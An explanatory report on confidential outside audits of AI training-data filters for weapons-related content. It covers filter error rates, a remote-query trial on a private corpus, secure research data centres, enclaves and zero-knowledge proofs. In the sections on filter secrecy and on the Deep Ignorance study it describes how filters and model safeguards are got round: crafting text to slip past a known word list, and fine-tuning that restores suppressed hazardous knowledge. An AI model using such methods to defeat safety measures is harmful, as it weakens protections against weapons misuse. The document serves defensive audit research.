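# Confidential third-party audits of AI training data and filtering pipelines

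## What an audit of training data checks and why it is confidential

In a training-data audit, someone outside an AI company examines the text the company used to train a language model, or the programs and records behind that text, and reports whether the company's account of it is accurate. The audit is confidential if the auditor sees material that stays hidden from everyone else. Some developers say that before training they remove documents that could help someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons. They reason that a model that never read this material will be hard to coax into supplying it. Outsiders can rarely check whether the documents were removed, because both the data and the code used to filter it are secret.

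### The corpus and the filter

Developers build a language model by training a neural network to predict the next piece of text across an enormous body of writing, called the pretraining corpus. The corpus usually contains web pages, books, scientific papers and computer code. Developers measure its size in tokens, the word pieces that a program called the tokenizer cuts text into before training.

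Training corpora have grown fast. Meta trained Llama 2 on about 1.8 trillion tokens and Llama 3 on 15.6 trillion, and Alibaba used 18 trillion for Qwen2.5, according to the model descriptions in *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry* (2026). DeepSeek reports more than 32 trillion for its V4 models. These counts depend on the tokenizer. The technical report *Motif 3* (2026) puts one corpus at about 12.5 trillion tokens by the model's own tokenizer and at more than 15 trillion by any of the others its developers compared. An auditor who compares the count in a filter's log with the count in a training log has to make sure both come from the same tokenizer, because a difference in tokenizers alone can produce a gap of a fifth.

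In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered a corpus of about 500 billion tokens that held some 410 million documents. At the same ratio, 32 trillion tokens would be around 26 billion documents. A person reading one document a minute, day and night, would need about 50,000 years to read them all.

Software does the filtering, usually in steps that begin with the one needing the least computation. It first searches each document for listed terms, such as the names of pathogens or laboratory techniques, and keeps any document with too few of them. In *Deep Ignorance*, more than nine in ten documents passed this step. The rest go to a classifier, a small model trained on labelled examples to score how hazardous a text is, and the software removes documents that score above a chosen threshold. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (2025), Chen,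 Tucker and colleagues at Anthropic skipped the word list and scored every document. The method in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) filters single tokens instead of whole documents, so an audit of such a filter could not simply count the missing documents.

Precision and recall measure how well a filter sorts documents. Precision is the share of flagged documents that are hazardous, so a filter with low precision wastes good text. Recall is the share of hazardous documents that the filter flags, so low recall leaves hazardous text in the data. In tests by O'Brien and colleagues, the word list alone had a recall of 98 percent and a precision of 44 to 58 percent, depending on the test set, which is about right for a first pass that takes little compute.

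Neither the precision nor the recall figure can be applied directly to a real corpus. The test set was built so that between a third and a half of its documents were hazardous. The list flagged 8.4 percent of documents in actual web text, so a precision of 44 percent there would mean that nearly 4 percent of ordinary web pages concern biology with a possible weapons use, which is hard to believe. The recall figure is also uncertain because most of the hazardous test documents were scientific papers or machine rewrites of them, which give little idea of how well the list would catch the same knowledge in a forum thread.

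### Four claims an auditor could test

A developer that reports filtering its training data is making at least four claims: that the filter is well designed, that it ran on all the data, that little hazardous material remains, and that the released model was trained on the filtered data. Any one of these claims can be false even if the others are true, and each requires different evidence.

To judge the design, an auditor needs the word list, the classifier, the threshold and a set of labelled documents that resemble the corpus. The labelled documents are the easiest of these to get wrong. Chen and colleagues ranked their classifiers on synthetic documents written by a language model. A large model with a written definition of harmful content in its prompt did best, with an F1 score (a single figure that combines precision and recall, with 1 as the maximum) of 0.96, against 0.94 for a small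 model fine-tuned on examples. The large model needed too much compute to run on every document, so they tried it as a second step after the small one. Models trained on the output of that two-step filter did slightly better on questions about CBRN weapons, although the filter was meant to make them do worse, so an auditor who saw only the test scores would have endorsed the wrong filter. Chen and colleagues suspect that real documents differ too much from the synthetic ones.

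An audit checks whether the filter ran on all the training data, which usually comes from many sources. Public Nemotron datasets, for example, make up only about 70 percent of the *Motif 3* corpus. Training also runs in stages, often with more scientific text near the end. A developer could filter its web crawl carefully but forget a batch of licensed journals or a set of textbooks generated by another model. An auditor could find that gap only from job logs that record how many documents from each source entered and left the filter.

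Even a good filter applied to the whole corpus misses some hazardous documents. If, hypothetically, one document in 10,000 were hazardous in a corpus of 26 billion, there would be 2.6 million hazardous documents, and a filter with 98 percent recall would leave in about 52,000 of them. An auditor has to search the text that the filter kept to find out what remains. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) cites researchers who found hateful, sexual and child-abuse material that others had overlooked in widely used training datasets. They could search these datasets because they were open.

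Outsiders are most likely to take for granted the claim that the released model was trained on the filtered data. Chen and colleagues trained their models in pairs, one on filtered data and one on unfiltered data. A developer that experiments with filtering may well have both datasets and both models, so even a perfect report on the filter would not show which model it released. Showing that requires data lineage, meaning records that trace each piece of data from its source to the training run.

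Testing a trained model gives only weak evidence about how its training data was filtered. In *Auditing AI*, Cen, Fabrizio and colleagues argue that access to the trained model gives an auditor the most flexibility and the least ambiguity, since quite different systems can come out of the same training data. They are right when the question is how the model behaves, but a claim about filtering concerns how the data was prepared. At the threshold that Chen and colleagues chose, filtering cut accuracy on a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge from 33.7 to 30.8 percent, where guessing scores 25 percent. They could measure the drop because they had a matching model trained on unfiltered data, which an outsider with only the filtered model would lack.

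OpenAI's gpt-oss models, which it released in August 2025 for anyone to download, are a good test of how much an outsider can learn from a public statement. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) covers the filtering in one sentence. OpenAI filtered the pretraining data for harmful content, especially hazardous biosecurity knowledge, "by reusing the CBRN pre-training filters from GPT-4o", an earlier OpenAI model. The card gives the size of the corpus as "trillions of tokens".

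A reader learns from that sentence that a filter exists, roughly what it targets and where it came from. The sentence doesn't give the filter's threshold, its error rates or the share of documents it removed. The threshold alone matters a good deal. In *Deep Ignorance*, changing it while keeping the same word list and classifier cut the share of documents removed from the last training stage from about 5 percent to 2 percent. The reader also can't tell which sources the filter covered, or whether anyone sampled what was left. The reused filter may also do worse on the gpt-oss corpus, which OpenAI describes as focused on science, coding and general knowledge, if it was tuned on a different mix of text.

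OpenAI ran a demanding test of the finished model by fine-tuning gpt-oss-120b the way an attacker might. Its internal safety group concluded that the result still fell short of the company's "High" capability threshold for biological and chemical risk. The test would have had the same result if the filter did little and the model was simply not strong enough. The model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained network) are public, so outsiders already have about as much access to the model as anyone could grant, but they still cannot check OpenAI's claim about filtering.

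### Four reasons for secrecy

The trade secrets at stake are mostly the filter code, the proportions of the data mixture, and the order of the processing steps. Cen and colleagues rate the training procedure as the part of the pipeline most likely to reveal intellectual property. Even developers that publish their models' weights withhold these details. DeepSeek's report on V4, for example, names no specific datasets or licence sources, according to The Decoder's *As agentic AI pushes rivals to raise prices and cap usage*. Another concern is that auditors who work for several companies may unintentionally carry know-how from one to another. Casper and colleagues reply that a developer's own employees may be a bigger source of leaks, because AI companies regularly try to hire each other's researchers.

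Privacy is a separate reason for confidentiality, because a web crawl contains the names, addresses and medical histories of people who never agreed to let an auditor read them. NTIA's *AI System Access For Researchers and Other Third Parties* (2024), from the US Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, lists privacy among the main risks of outside access and recommends vetting researchers and limiting what they can see. Privacy concerns restrict reading raw documents, and restrict copying them even more, but they are much less of an obstacle to using statistics, such as how many documents a filter removed from each source.

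Copyright makes it legally risky for a developer to share its list of sources or let an auditor search the corpus freely. Whether training on copyrighted work counts as fair use is still in legal dispute, and Casper and colleagues observe that auditors may need the training data to assess it. In comments to NTIA, some respondents wanted creators to be able to request access to datasets and look for their own work. A search tool that finds documents about anthrax will also find a copyrighted novel, and an auditor's notes could become evidence in a lawsuit. A developer concerned about this will prefer an auditor who runs a fixed set of queries about weapons to one who can browse the corpus.

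The last reason for confidentiality is specific to hazardous data. An information hazard is true information whose spread could help someone cause harm, and a filter that works gathers the most dangerous documents in the corpus in one place. The filter's word list and threshold are also sensitive, because someone who has them can write text that the filter misses. A non-disclosure agreement may satisfy a company that fears its competitors, but it does little to protect an auditor's laptop from a thief or a foreign intelligence service.

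These reasons apply at different points in an audit. The information hazard arises when the auditor measures precision by reading the documents the filter flagged. Privacy and copyright matter when the auditor measures recall, because that means reading what the filter passed, which is billions of ordinary documents full of personal details and copyrighted text.

### Kinds of access

Casper and colleagues supplied much of the vocabulary for describing an auditor's access. They took three terms from software testing and added a fourth. With black-box access, the auditor can only send the model queries and read its answers. With white-box access, the auditor can also inspect the model's internals, including its weights, and retrain it. Grey-box access is anything in between. The term they added, outside-the-box access, covers information about how the developer built and deployed the system,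 including data, code, documentation and the results of internal tests. They argue that evaluating data requires outside-the-box access, which no amount of access to the model can replace, and the gpt-oss case supports this.

They also think the risk of leaks is manageable, and they borrow safeguards from other fields. Auditors could develop tests on mock data, then submit them to run on the real dataset. Or they could work on the developer's premises, much as International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors do at nuclear sites. Contracts and professional rules would cover the remaining risk, as in financial auditing.

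The "outside-the-box" category includes both a two-page summary of a dataset and the dataset itself. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) make finer distinctions in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, separating access to the model, information about the model, and the time an evaluator gets. Training data is one of their four kinds of information, along with deployment settings, internal evaluations and safety measures, and each kind has three levels of disclosure. The table sets their levels for training data against the four filtering claims. The last column is an interpretation and not part of their scheme.

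| Level | What the auditor receives | Claims it helps to test |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Excluded topics and sources, dual-use topics left in, subjects covered in later training | None directly |
| Substantial | Share of dual-use data, its spread across languages and media, estimates of how much got past the filters | Little hazardous material remains, on the developer's own figures |
| Comprehensive | Full composition, curation and filtering criteria, methods for synthetic data, controlled querying of the datasets | The filter is well designed; little remains; in part, that it ran on all the data |

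"Dual-use" here means useful for both legitimate work and weapons. No level includes a record that links the corpus to a particular training run, so an auditor who had everything on the list would still have to trust the developer about which data trained the released model.

Practice in January 2026 fell far short of the bottom row. Charnock and colleagues wrote that no frontier AI company appeared to have given outside evaluators more than the minimal level on training data, though they relied on public information and private arrangements may have gone further. Even the middle tier of their overall scheme, which they regard as the current state of the art, requires only that level for training data.

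Time may limit an audit as much as secrecy does. Under the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, 20 business days is appropriate for most model evaluations, and outside evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a week or less. O'Brien and colleagues needed about a day and a half on 80 high-end processors to filter some 550 billion tokens. Filtering 32 trillion tokens on the same machines would take around three months. More processors would shorten the run, but they would have to be the developer's own as long as the data must stay on its servers.

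## Secure research data centres and a trial on a private training corpus

Long before AI developers faced the same problem, government statisticians needed a way to let outsiders study confidential records without giving them copies. In Britain they use secure research data centres, also called trusted research environments, where approved researchers analyse the records under supervision and take away only results that staff have checked. In 2024 two nonprofits, OpenMined and EleutherAI, tried a version of this approach on text for training a language model.

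### The Five Safes at the Office for National Statistics

The UK's Office for National Statistics (ONS) runs the Secure Research Service, which had 868 active projects in July 2026. ONS organises its controls under the Five Safes, a framework it developed with other data providers in the 2010s, according to the British government's page *The Five Safes Framework*. The framework splits the decision to grant access into five parts: who may use the data (safe people), for what purpose (safe projects), where (safe settings), in what form (safe data) and what they may take away (safe outputs). *Five Safe Framework*, guidance from the British health data institute HDR UK, treats the five as adjustable controls, so a centre that offers very detailed records can compensate with stricter limits on where they are used.

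Researchers first need accreditation to use the service. ONS checks their qualifications or experience. They also need to attend a training session and pass an online test, according to *ONS Safe Researcher Training (ONS-SRT)* from SCADR, the Scottish data research centre. Accreditation expires, and renewing it requires passing the test again.

A Research Accreditation Panel must approve the project itself before the researcher can access any data, according to *trusted research environments*, a guide from ADR UK, a programme that funds research on government records. ONS accepts only ethical projects with a public benefit.

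ONS gives each project one of three access levels, based on its most restricted dataset, that determine where the researcher may work. At level 1, the researcher has to book a terminal in an ONS office or in a SafePod, a small secure room usually found at a university. Level 2 also allows access from the researcher's own office, if the employer meets ONS's security standards. Level 3 also allows access from home, but only at the address on the registration form. ONS bans phones except for receiving login codes, forbids all access from abroad and monitors the system continuously. It also de-identifies the records, including by removing names, before anyone sees them.

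In the last step, output checking, ONS staff check any table or chart that a researcher wants to take out of the service for anything that could identify a person or a business. For its own records, England's Department for Education keeps the service's default threshold of 10, so researchers normally can't take out a count of fewer than 10 pupils, although zeros may be released (DfE, 2026). If a table showed that two pupils at a named school had been expelled, their neighbours could probably work out who they were.

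The rules also have to stop readers from working out a hidden small count by subtracting the other counts in a table from the total. For data on children in need of social services, researchers may therefore have to hide the next smallest number as well. Checkers also refuse successive regressions whose samples differ by too few observations, since the difference between the results could expose the people who were in only one of the samples. A researcher can ask to release a count below the threshold by showing that it identifies nobody, and the data owner decides. DfE wants such requests only when the number is vital to the research.

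At ONS the researcher can still scroll through individual records. OpenSAFELY, a British platform for research on patients' health records, doesn't allow this. Researchers write and test their code on dummy data, made-up records with the same structure as the real ones. The platform then runs the code on the real records, which the researchers never see. OpenSAFELY's *Releasing research outputs from the Level 4 server* describes two rounds of output checking, in which researchers first apply disclosure controls to their own results and trained checkers then review them.

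Because OpenSAFELY researchers work from dummy data, they have to anticipate problems they might have spotted in the real rows, such as a column that means something other than its label suggests. But the approach is attractive for a training corpus because the auditor doesn't have to read anyone's medical history or any instructions for making a weapon.

### The OpenMined and EleutherAI trial

OpenMined writes PySyft, an open-source program that lets an outsider run code on data held by someone else. EleutherAI is a research group that trains and studies language models. After several months of collaboration, they described their joint experiment in *Third-party evaluation to identify risks in LLMs' training data*, an OpenMined post dated 31 October 2024. EleutherAI published almost the same text on its own site, so the two posts are one account of the trial, by the people who ran it.

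The trial tested whether an outside evaluator could determine if a private training dataset contained knowledge about particular biological agents without reading the dataset. EleutherAI hosted the data, and queries went through OpenMined's software. The dataset held over 200,000 documents. Most were ordinary web pages from Falcon-RefinedWeb, a large filtered web crawl, and some came from OpenOrca, a collection of questions and answers for training chatbots. The rest came from a non-public dataset, dense with sensitive information about the agents, from the UK AI Safety Institute, a government body now called the AI Security Institute. These documents represented the hazardous material an auditor would be looking for.

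The agents were fairly harmless, so the two groups could publish what they had searched for. One was *Bacillus subtilis*, a soil bacterium common in basic research. The other two were the influenza virus and respiratory syncytial virus (RSV), which causes mild illness in most adults but can make small children and old people seriously ill.

The evaluator began with mock data, which had the same fields and layout as the real dataset but none of its contents. The evaluator used it to learn what a query could ask for, then wrote the query in ordinary Python and tested it on the mock data. The evaluator then submitted the code to EleutherAI, which could request changes or approve it. After approval, the code ran on the real data where it was stored. EleutherAI inspected the results before releasing them, and the evaluator received a summary that contained none of the documents.

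OpenMined's public code repository *llm-training-data-eval* (2024) shows how a developer could set this up with two servers. The evaluator can log in to the first, which holds only mock data. The second holds the real data inside the developer's own network and has no connection to the first. A member of the developer's staff transfers approved code to the second server and approved results back to the first. The repository describes a fictional AI company, and the trial's own arrangement may have been simpler.

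*Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (Beers and Toner, 2025) describes an earlier, similar use of PySyft with a company's data. In 2023, the video platform Dailymotion used it to let outside researchers study its recommendation algorithm. The researchers worked from mock data, and Dailymotion reviewed their code. They found that the algorithm did not disproportionately promote highly suggestive videos. Dailymotion had uploaded the data itself, which matters more when an outsider is checking a safety claim.

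### How the search worked

The evaluator looked for the three agents with TF-IDF, short for term frequency-inverse document frequency. It is an old and cheap way of ranking documents by how strongly they concern a word. In its simplest form the score of a word in a document is

score = (share of the document's words that are this word) × log(all documents ÷ documents that contain the word)

The first factor is higher when a document uses the word often. The second is higher for rare words, which are a better guide to a document's subject than common ones. If 20 of 200,000 documents contain "subtilis", the ratio is 10,000, and its natural logarithm is about 9.2. A 500-word page that contains "subtilis" five times then scores 0.01 × 9.2, or 0.092. A word that appears in half of all documents has a second factor of only about 0.7, so five uses on the same page would score 0.007.

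When the query is a single word, the second factor is the same for every document, so in this simple form the ranking depends only on the word's share of each document's text. A supplier's long catalogue that mentions a bacterium once gets a very low score. OpenMined found that many of the documents the search missed concerned products and reagents, and this may be part of the reason. The method also doesn't account for meaning, so a search for "RSV" won't match "respiratory syncytial virus", and one for "influenza" won't match "flu", unless someone adds those terms to the query.

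### What the search found and missed

OpenMined and EleutherAI could measure precision and recall because they knew which documents were hazardous. The first four columns of the table give their results. The document counts in the second column come from applying the published percentages to 200,000 documents. The last three columns show what the same precision and recall would produce in a corpus with 1,000 hazardous documents about each agent.

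| Query | Share of documents flagged | Precision | Recall | Hazardous documents found | Hazardous documents missed | Other documents flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "subtilis" | 0.01% (about 20) | 0.79 | 0.79 | 790 | 210 | 210 |
| "RSV" | 0.03% (about 60) | 0.11 | 0.60 | 600 | 400 | about 4,850 |
| "influenza" | 0.03% (about 60) | 0.21 | 0.57 | 570 | 430 | about 2,140 |

The best of the three queries would miss a fifth of the hazardous documents, and the worst would miss more than two fifths. Someone would have to sort through roughly 5,450 documents to find 600 about RSV.

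OpenMined attributes the better result for "subtilis" to the word having few written variants. "RSV" is harder to search for because it has many variants and is also the abbreviation of the Revised Standard Version of the Bible, which appears on many web pages. The low precision for "influenza" may be less of a failure than it looks, because OpenMined counted a hit as correct only if it was one of the known dangerous documents. An ordinary page about flu vaccination would count as a mistake even though it is about influenza.

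The figures are based on very few documents. The rounded percentages imply that the dataset held about 20 hazardous documents on *Bacillus subtilis*, 11 on RSV and 22 on influenza. Finding one more RSV document would have raised recall from 0.60 to about 0.69. OpenMined writes that the evaluation flagged roughly 60 documents, but the three percentages imply a total of about 140. Both numbers can be right only if the queries returned mostly the same documents. That seems unlikely for a soil bacterium and two respiratory viruses, though the results for the two viruses could well overlap.

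OpenMined's stated purpose was to get a yes-or-no answer to whether the training data contained the agent at all, and a recall of 0.57 can be enough for that. If the search missed documents independently of one another, it would overlook a single influenza document 43 percent of the time, but all of five documents only about 1.5 percent of the time. Misses are probably not independent, since a search that fails on one reagent catalogue will tend to fail on the next. A larger problem is that a yes-or-no answer is of little use for checking a filter, because any big web crawl contains pages about influenza. To check a developer's claim that it removed most hazardous biology, an auditor has to estimate how much is left.

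Better search methods would help, and the access arrangement doesn't rule them out, since PySyft can run any Python code that the data owner approves. OpenMined chose TF-IDF as an illustration and considered semantic search, which compares the meaning of texts, but didn't test it. The long word list from *Deep Ignorance* had much higher recall on its own test set than any of the queries here, so the weak results reflect the limits of one-word searches more than those of remote querying.

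Measuring recall in a real audit would be much harder than in the trial, because nobody would have a list of the hazardous documents. OpenMined concluded that an evaluator should test a search independently before running it remotely. This is sensible, but it only works if the evaluator's test documents resemble the hidden corpus more closely than Chen and colleagues' synthetic documents seem to have resembled the corpus in their trial. An auditor could instead copy the trial's design by planting labelled documents in the developer's corpus and counting how many the search returned. This would show how well the search finds documents like the planted ones, provided the developer couldn't recognise them and make sure the search returned them.

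Results are also harder to review in a larger corpus. EleutherAI could look through about 60 flagged documents by hand. A query that flagged 0.03 percent of 26 billion documents would return nearly 8 million. Neither the developer nor the auditor could read them all, so they would have to draw a sample, and the sample's size would limit how much the auditor could conclude.

### Fitting the Five Safes to a training corpus

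Safe settings are the easiest element to apply to audits of training data. A developer can put an auditor in a locked room with a terminal that has no internet connection, or keep the auditor off site and run their submitted code on an isolated server. OpenMined argues for remote execution in its repository, because visits are expensive and limit an auditor to the time spent on site. Remote execution is also safer for weapons-relevant documents, because a locked room protects hazardous text less well than census records. ONS's phone ban stops a researcher from photographing a screen, but a biologist who reads a working method for making a pathogen more dangerous can remember it after leaving.

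"Safe people" also has a fairly direct counterpart, since an auditor needs training and perhaps a security clearance. ONS vets researchers who want to study the population, and it usually has little at stake in what they find. But an AI developer that vetted its own auditors would be choosing who checks its claims. A separate body would have to accredit the auditors, much as the Research Accreditation Panel accredits projects at ONS.

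Project approval raises the same conflict and a second one, because an ONS panel approves a project's fixed purpose in advance, while an auditor often learns what to look for during the audit. A search for one toxin may turn up an archive of chemistry papers that was never filtered, which the auditor will then want to search. In the PySyft workflow, each change of direction needs new code and a new approval, and each request shows the developer what the auditor suspects. EleutherAI had nothing to gain from that knowledge, but a developer under audit could remove the archive before approving the query.

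Safe data is the control that fits a training corpus least well. ONS can de-identify a table because names and addresses sit in known columns. In a training corpus, a name can appear anywhere in billions of pages, and any program that removed names would make mistakes. Hazardous content is a deeper problem because the auditor is there to find it. If the developer removed it to make the data safe to inspect, the auditor would report a clean corpus. Mock data avoids this problem by keeping the auditor away from the real text, but the auditor must then design the search without having seen the text it will run on. HDR UK treats the controls as adjustable, so by its logic a corpus with no safe data needs tighter settings and stricter output checks to compensate.

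Output checks would need different rules, however. ONS blocks small counts because they can identify people, but in an audit of hazardous data a small count may be the main finding. An auditor who discovers four documents with detailed instructions for a nerve agent has to be able to report that number. Under ONS's default threshold, the auditor in the trial could not have exported the number of *Bacillus subtilis* documents that the search missed, which was also about four. A count that small reveals very little about a corpus of billions of documents. Excerpts need checking because a few lines of text can contain a dangerous method, a person's address or a passage from a copyrighted book. Exact totals for each source could also reveal the data mixture.

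Who checks the results also matters. ONS staff check results for confidentiality and have no reason to prefer one finding over another. In the trial, EleutherAI checked the results of a search of its own data. A developer in that position could call a bad result confidential and withhold it. The auditor and developer could guard against this by agreeing in advance which figures the developer must release regardless of the result, such as the number of flagged documents in each hazard category.

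### Proving which data the query searched

In the trial, EleutherAI supplied the dataset, made or approved everything the evaluator saw, ran the code and released the summary. The evaluator could not independently verify that the code ran unaltered or on the right data. EleutherAI was a partner in a demonstration and had no motive to cheat, but a developer with a poor filter could run the query on a cleaned copy of its corpus and send the auditor a result that was accurate only for that copy.

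OpenMined acknowledged this gap in its plans for future work. It wanted to give evaluators high confidence that the evaluation "took place as specified and based on the data promised for analysis". The gap still places any such audit low on the four-level assurance scale that Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose for audits of AI companies in *Frontier AI Auditing*. They consider the top two levels not yet technically or organisationally feasible, and only the highest would let an auditor rule out material deception by the company.

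One proposed remedy is the secure enclave, a protected area of a computer chip that even the computer's owner cannot look into. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, describe two guarantees it offers. Privacy means whoever runs the computer cannot see the data in the enclave. Veracity means they cannot pretend to run one program while running another. As used in the trial, PySyft gave EleutherAI a good deal of privacy but gave the evaluator no guarantee of veracity.

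An enclave provides veracity through hashes and signatures. A hash is a short fingerprint of a file, and changing even one character of the file changes the hash. As the enclave starts up, it hashes each layer of its software and signs the hashes with a key derived from secrets that the manufacturer burned into the chip. An outsider checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificate and compares the hashes with those of the software that should be running. To learn much from the comparison, the outsider must be able to rebuild the software from public source code and get an identical copy. Otherwise the hash shows only that some fixed program is running, not which one. The manufacturer and the company running the computer could still defeat the system by working together.

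*Attestable Audits* (2025) proposes a protocol in which the enclave runs the audit and then publishes a signed statement that ties the result to the hashes of the model and the audit material. The same could be done for a corpus by replacing the model's hash with the dataset's. The auditor could then be sure that the query ran on a dataset with that hash, and a second auditor could confirm a year later that it was the same dataset. Proving that the developer trained its released model on that dataset would require further records.

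The working examples so far test models, not training data. The first was in 2024, when OpenMined, staff from the UK AI Safety Institute and Anthropic ran a biology test on GPT-2, an old public model. The test set was also public, and Trask and colleagues report that the sample had five rows. They also describe a pilot that used confidential material. Google DeepMind put its Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite model into an enclave, and AVERI, a nonprofit that works on AI auditing, supplied unreleased prompts from the industry consortium MLCommons covering weapons, cyberattacks and other hazards. Google could not see the prompts or the answers, and AVERI could not see the model's weights. Singapore's AI safety institute ran a similar test with its own prompts.

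Trask and colleagues, half of whom work at Google, also describe gaps in the pilot. Some of Google's code was proprietary, and rewriting it with open-source parts would have taken too much engineering, so AVERI accepted code that it could not fully inspect. Outsiders could not build an identical copy of the enclave's operating system. Google's own service checked and signed the statements about what the enclave was running, even though Google's model was under test. These gaps left the auditor relying on trust in Google, which an audit is meant to reduce.

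For a corpus search, the most useful feature of the design may be that it hides each side's code. An auditor could keep a list of dangerous terms secret, so the developer couldn't clean the data to match it. The developer would see only that the hidden code uses functions from an agreed list, none of which can send data out of the enclave. The results do leave the enclave, though, and a hidden query could encode sentences from the corpus in what looks like a table of numbers. Someone would still have to limit the form of the output, for example to a fixed set of counts. Trask and colleagues found that computing power was no longer the main obstacle. Legal agreements and code review took more effort, and a corpus audit with many rounds of queries would need a lot of both.

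A second group of remedies does not need trusted hardware. A zero-knowledge proof lets one party convince another that it carried out a computation correctly without revealing the inputs. *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues, 2024) introduced a scheme based on such proofs, ZKAudit, several months before the OpenMined trial. The developer publishes cryptographic commitments to its dataset and its model's weights, which hide the data and weights but prevent the developer from changing them later. It also publishes a proof that the weights came from training on that dataset. An auditor can then request any calculation on the data, such as a count of documents that mention a toxin, and the developer returns the answer with a proof that it did the calculation correctly.

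In theory this closes the gap completely, including the link between the dataset and the model, but the amount of computation it needs is a problem. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) rates proving a training run as substantially harder than proving a single use of a model, because training is long, partly random and vastly larger. Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026) say in *zkLLMPoT* that proving the full training process takes a prohibitive amount of computation for models of the kind now in use. Their own system needs far less, and for a model with 13 billion parameters it produced proofs for the operations they covered in 131 seconds. It needs less because it leaves out the training data. The developer commits to a finished model, the auditor picks some test text, and the developer proves how well the model predicts it. This does not show which documents a filter removed. *ZKPROV*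 (2025) does cover the dataset, offering a proof that a model is tied to an approved one, with an emphasis on fields such as health care, where an institution has to authorise the data first.

A developer can also refuse a query, and neither enclaves nor proofs prevent this. Beers and Toner point out that in every PySyft deployment up to early 2025, the owner of the data or model could approve or deny each question. They suggest legislation as a fallback for research that owners would rather decline. Their example is the Platform Accountability and Transparency Act, a bill in the US Congress that would require social media companies to give access to internal information to researchers whose projects the National Science Foundation had vetted.

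## The UK AI Security Institute as research partner and possible auditor

A developer may find it harder to refuse a government than a nonprofit such as OpenMined. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests AI models for dangerous capabilities and supplied the hazardous documents for the private-corpus trial. Its staff also helped run the *Deep Ignorance* experiment. This experience would help AISI audit a developer's filter, but AISI would be a poor judge of any filter it had helped design.

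### How the Deep Ignorance filter worked

O'Brien and colleagues came from EleutherAI, AISI and the University of Oxford, and seven of the ten list AISI as an affiliation. They tested whether a model trained without material on a hazardous subject would still lack knowledge of it after someone downloaded the model and tried to retrain it. So they could publish their work, they used a proxy subject, biology that is related to biological weapons but fairly harmless in itself. Their material came from WMDP-Bio, a public set of multiple-choice questions with a companion collection of 24,453 documents, mostly scientific papers.

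A language model extracted key terms from those documents to make the word list, which has about 6,000 entries. The filter flagged any document that contained at least two of these terms. It flagged 8.4 percent of documents in the main corpus and 9.36 percent in a final 50-billion-token training stage with more specialised text. A classifier could then review the flagged documents. The team had built it by fine-tuning ModernBERT-Large, a small language model, on 198,184 labelled documents to tell the proxy material from ordinary biology and general text.

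The classifier was used less for the paper's two main filtered models than this description suggests. For both, the word list alone filtered the main corpus, so the software removed every flagged document, nearly 35 million in all. The list alone also filtered the final-stage data for the "strong filter" model. For the "weak filter" model, the classifier reviewed the documents flagged in that stage and cleared nearly half of them, so the software removed only 4.96 percent. An auditor told that a developer has a two-stage filter would need to ask which filter stage ran on which data.

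The classifier used about 0.83 percent as much computation as training the model. The computation it needs depends on the amount of text, not the size of the model, so its share would be about a tenth as large for a model ten times larger trained on the same text. The computation required gives a developer little reason not to filter.

### What filtering did to the models

O'Brien and colleagues trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, identical except for their data. They then had to correct the test, because always choosing the longest answer scores 46 percent on the original WMDP-Bio questions, compared with 25 percent for random guessing. They removed the questions that three other models could answer from the options alone, which left 868. They also scored a second set of 1,076 questions by the probability the model assigned to each answer on its own, so that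 it couldn't compare the options. The filtered models did no better than chance on that second set.

Filtering hardly changed general ability. O'Brien and colleagues tested general knowledge, everyday reasoning and reading comprehension, and the only decline they report in EleutherAI's summary is a slight drop in general knowledge under the strong filter. They concluded that filtering too little is a more common problem than filtering too much. They are more cautious in the paper, where they warn that removing so much text could affect a model in ways that standard benchmarks miss.

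To imitate an attacker, the researchers fine-tuned the models on 305 million tokens of the hazardous proxy text for up to 10,000 steps, which took about 17 hours on two high-end processors. The filtered models learned some of the material but still scored below the unfiltered one. Circuit breaking, the main rival safeguard, trains a finished model so that hazardous text disrupts its internal processing. It failed after a small amount of fine-tuning. Even fine-tuning on Wikipedia text with no hazardous biology restored the knowledge that circuit breaking had suppressed, but it did not change the filtered models' scores.

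The paper concedes that an attacker who can run 100 steps can probably run 10,000. Good text may be harder to get. The WMDP questions and datasets, which cover more than biology, cost over $200,000 to make, and real weapons material would probably require rarer expertise.

Filtering failed when the hazardous text was in the prompt. The team took 1,000 abstracts of biology papers, had a language model write a question about each, and tested the models with and without the abstract in the prompt. The filtered models scored close to chance without the abstract, but almost as well as the unfiltered model with it. Circuit breaking helped here, but no defence withstood an attack that combined fine-tuning with supplied text. So even a flawless audit of a filter would not show how much a model could help someone who gave it a search engine.

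### What an auditor could take from the study

An auditor could run the published code as a reference filter on a sample of a developer's corpus and compare its decisions with those of the developer's own filter. The documents on which the two filters disagree are a sensible place to start reading, and the auditor needn't assume that either filter is right.

The Wikipedia experiment suggests a test for a finished model. If a developer claims that its model never learned some area of biology, but a short training run on harmless text brings that knowledge out, the model must already have had it. The filter therefore either missed a good deal or never ran on some of the data. This test provides better evidence than the model's ordinary answers, and the auditor needs permission to fine-tune the model but not to see the corpus. A model that passes might still have learned the material and have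 a more durable safeguard hiding it. It is also unclear whether the results would hold for much larger models, since the models in the experiment were small and well behind the best models of their size.

AISI's staff are also an asset, though its experience is mostly in testing. O'Brien, who was at EleutherAI, led the filtering and the training. AISI's Stephen Casper led the attacks on the models and the work on rival safeguards. His earlier paper supplied the terms for kinds of auditor access. Testing experience is a good background for an auditor, and this division of work gives AISI less of a stake in this particular filter than its share of the authorship suggests.

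The study is less useful as a test set. The filter's word list came from the WMDP papers, and the WMDP questions drew on the same papers. A hazardous subject that those papers don't cover would get past the filter, and testing with the questions wouldn't detect the gap. If a developer copied the published filter and an auditor checked it against WMDP, the filter would look better than it was.

The study also did not address the problem of secrecy. The corpus was public web text and the team ran every step itself, so nobody had to check that the filter had run or that the data was genuine.

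### What the agreements say about data

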